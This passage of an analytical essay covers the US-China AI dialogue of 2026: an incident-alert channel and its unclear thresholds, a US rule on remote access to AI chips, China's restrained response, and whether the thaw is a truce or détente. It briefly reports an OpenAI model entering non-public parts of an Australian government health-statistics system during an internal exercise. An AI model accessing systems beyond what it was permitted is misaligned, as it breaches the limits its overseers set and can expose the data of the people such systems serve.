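By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

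How fast a warning travels depends on who staffs the dialogue. If an alert goes to the US Treasury and He Lifeng's office, economic officials will have to pass it on to people who can read server logs. If it goes straight to technical agencies, they will need authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that an endorsement by the two leaders yields "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

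An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set the threshold. During an internal exercise at OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under the American proposal of September, this would probably not count as a national security event for the United States or China. But a model that can get into an Australian government system might get into a Chinese one next, so Chinese officials might reasonably want to know about it. A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor events and could expose American companies' failures to a rival. A high threshold could let each government wait until the damage was obvious, when a warning is much less useful.

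It is also unclear what a warning would require of either government. The sender might owe only a short notice, or it might have to identify the model and explain how to block it. The receiver might promise not to retaliate while it checks. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without a shared understanding of how to respond, either government could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The two countries have moved up the scale of cooperation from talks to an incident channel on paper, but as far as the public can tell, they are still only holding talks.

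### 10 to 25 November

Two weeks in November put the new arrangements under strain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 November | Bessent describes the AI dialogue in a speech in New York |
| 13 November | The Board of Trade holds its first meeting, by video |
| 16 November | Washington files a rule on remote access to AI chips |
| 17 November | China threatens countermeasures and asks for talks |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
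| 24 November | China extends its pause on a ban on mineral exports |

In his speech, Bessent called the dialogue a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary of the dialogue lists neither subject, as EconoTimes noted, so they were not yet a joint agenda. Bessent also said Washington wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

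The chip rule followed six days later. Until then a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best processors could legally rent them by the hour in a data center in Malaysia or Thailand, because the chips themselves never entered China. Morrison Foerster sets out the main changes:

- Suppliers need a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
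- Suppliers need a license to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, which Washington considers likely routes for diversion. Qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.
- Factories that make or package chips for designers without American approval have fewer ways to show that a chip falls outside the controls.

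These changes could deprive Chinese companies of much of their advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 they would get nearly a third of that power from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports these figures and notes that the effect will depend on enforcement.

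Domestic politics explains the timing of the rule better than any plan to test Beijing. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and the administration could expect close questioning in Congress about chips reaching China.

The Commerce Department issued the rule but said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The Treasury was thus drafting new restrictions on China's AI industry while its secretary was promoting an AI dialogue with China.

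Beijing's first response was harsh but did not commit it to immediate action. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked to settle the dispute through talks. The ministry did not specify the countermeasures or set a deadline.

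Xi still went to Shenzhen's airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power, according to Ng. They met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and warned about Taiwan, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's account does not mention the chip rule, although Xi asked the two sides to address each other's economic concerns.

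On 24 November China extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States into January 2027. The suspension was due to expire three days later, so Beijing could have retaliated by letting it expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient because different American agencies have "different practices". That explanation is hard to believe, since the Commerce Department traced the rule to the Treasury and the White House when announcing it. But treating the rule as one agency's work allowed Beijing to hold back without appearing to accept the rule.

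Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce, with a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, put more weight on Huang, whom Nvidia had by then reinstated after Trump lobbied for it. Wilder thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return but might have announced it early as a message to Trump. Xi also wants calm relations with Washington before the 2027 party congress, which is expected to give him a fourth term. These explanations could all be true, and each gives China a reason to wait that is unrelated to AI safety.

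### No sign of the November round

The two governments had not announced a date for the AI dialogue by 17 November, and neither appears to have reported a November meeting by early December.

Officials may have met quietly, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. They may have postponed the round until Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. China may also have delayed it because of the chip rule. But Beijing publicly announced its suspensions in 2022 and 2024, partly to show displeasure. It has announced no suspension this time, so a missed deadline seems more likely.

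Zhao was describing how China kept the chip dispute from affecting the trade truce, which it could have ended that week in November. The AI dialogue, by contrast, had no announced meeting to cancel. The agreement to hold the dialogue remained in place after the new rule, but nobody yet knows whether the meetings will go ahead.

### Why the talks began and why they continued

The timing gives some support to the view that a thaw must come first. The two governments held no official AI talks during the tariff war. At one friendly summit they agreed to resume the talks, and at another they added the incident channel. Fudan University (2026) credits the Beijing meeting and its "strategic stability" formula with helping bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

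The delay after Busan suggests that something other than the truce prompted the AI talks. Tariffs fell in the autumn of 2025, but the governments did not agree to discuss AI until the following May. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about an AI safety dialogue for much of that time. Within six weeks of the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026, both governments wanted to talk, and Trump's trip to Beijing, which he had been planning since Busan, gave them an opportunity.

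The two sides might have found an occasion to talk anyway. At the height of the tariff war, with duties above 100 percent, negotiators took only about a month to meet in Geneva. If Mythos had appeared that spring, the same officials could have discussed it, although they would have had many other issues to deal with and been quicker to suspect each other of a trick.

The case for compartmentalization rests on the disputes the two governments tolerated while cooperating on AI. They agreed on the incident channel despite American accusations about copied models, with export controls formally excluded. They were still speaking of cooperation on AI safety on the day the new chip rule took effect. For a few months, practical cooperation existed alongside competition, as Xiao (2026) argues it should in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

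But China was patient in November partly because it had a truce to protect. Breaking off would have risked its tariff relief, its hope of delaying further controls, and a planned meeting in Miami. Brezhnev had similar reasons for receiving Nixon in May 1972 while American planes were bombing North Vietnam. A government more readily keeps one issue separate from others when it values the relationship, so the events of November fit the view that a thaw helps as well as the view that AI can be kept separate.

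Fear of new AI capabilities could explain both why the talks began and why a chip rule did not end them, since the rule made no existing model less dangerous. But American fear seems limited. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and Bessent thinks a Chinese lead would be worse than an accident. The two governments have not acted very afraid since September, either. The United States and the Soviet Union had their hotline working about ten weeks after they signed the agreement on it in 1963, but ten weeks after the Washington summit, Washington and Beijing have not announced who will answer an AI alert.

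### AI talks inside a trade channel

China's commerce ministry has said that follow-up to the September talks will go through the trade consultations. The truce those consultations support expires on 10 January 2027. By the end of the year, Greer expects to finish an investigation into Chinese industrial overcapacity that could lead to new tariffs. The Straits Times cites people familiar with the details as saying that the new tariffs would not push the total above the level agreed with China, but Beijing may still object. If the truce fails, Bessent and He will have to fight a trade war and manage the AI dialogue at the same time.

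A trade channel also encourages linkage, because when the same people negotiate over soybeans, magnets, chips and AI alerts, one of them will sooner or later offer a concession on one subject in exchange for a concession on another. When Greer excluded chips in September, he separated the agendas, as MacCarthy and Schonander advise, but the negotiators stayed the same.

When China retaliated over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, it cut talks on military affairs, climate, drugs and arms control but left trade talks alone. In the tariff war, negotiators met more often as the dispute grew worse, because both sides needed a way out. AI talks in the trade channel may therefore be safer from a crisis over Taiwan than they would be under the foreign ministry, but less safe from a quarrel over tariffs. The governments could avoid much of this risk for the incident channel by giving it its own staff, who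 would keep working when the negotiators stop.

### Whether this is détente

The Straits Times calls the present relationship a "detente", and there is a reasonable case for the word because the easing is deliberate and extends beyond trade. In Shenzhen, Xi said cooperation had produced results in counternarcotics, the return of illegal immigrants and work against telephone and online fraud. The governments have also agreed to talks on AI and nuclear risks and are working on military crisis communications. Trump and Xi have met three times in a year and plan a fourth meeting, which Bessent called unprecedented.

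Many analysts doubt that the underlying relationship has changed much. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. It put the economic "truce" in quotation marks and called it fragile. Before the September summit, Harding, also writing for Heritage, thought the meeting was unlikely to transform the relationship, and ChinaTechNews found more pomp than substance in the visit itself. Heritage is conservative and favors a hard line on China, but Ng, reporting from Shenzhen, also called the rapprochement fragile.

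Continuing quarrels between the United States and China do not rule out a détente. The United States and the Soviet Union fought through allies in Vietnam and Angola during the 1970s, a period historians still call détente. It is more useful to compare what each easing of tensions achieved on the weapons and technologies that mattered most. In SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev limited both missiles and missile defenses, while Trump and Xi have agreed to no comparable limits. Trump and Xi's main economic commitments are suspensions and purchases, and their latest extension of the truce was for two months. Both governments have added or drafted new controls on AI technology since September.

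"Truce" is therefore more accurate than "détente" for now, although the new dialogues could lead to something broader if they last. If so, Washington and Beijing agreed to build an incident channel without détente, while they were still in dispute over Taiwan and the chip controls. However, their presidents were willing to meet, and neither side wanted to resume the trade war.
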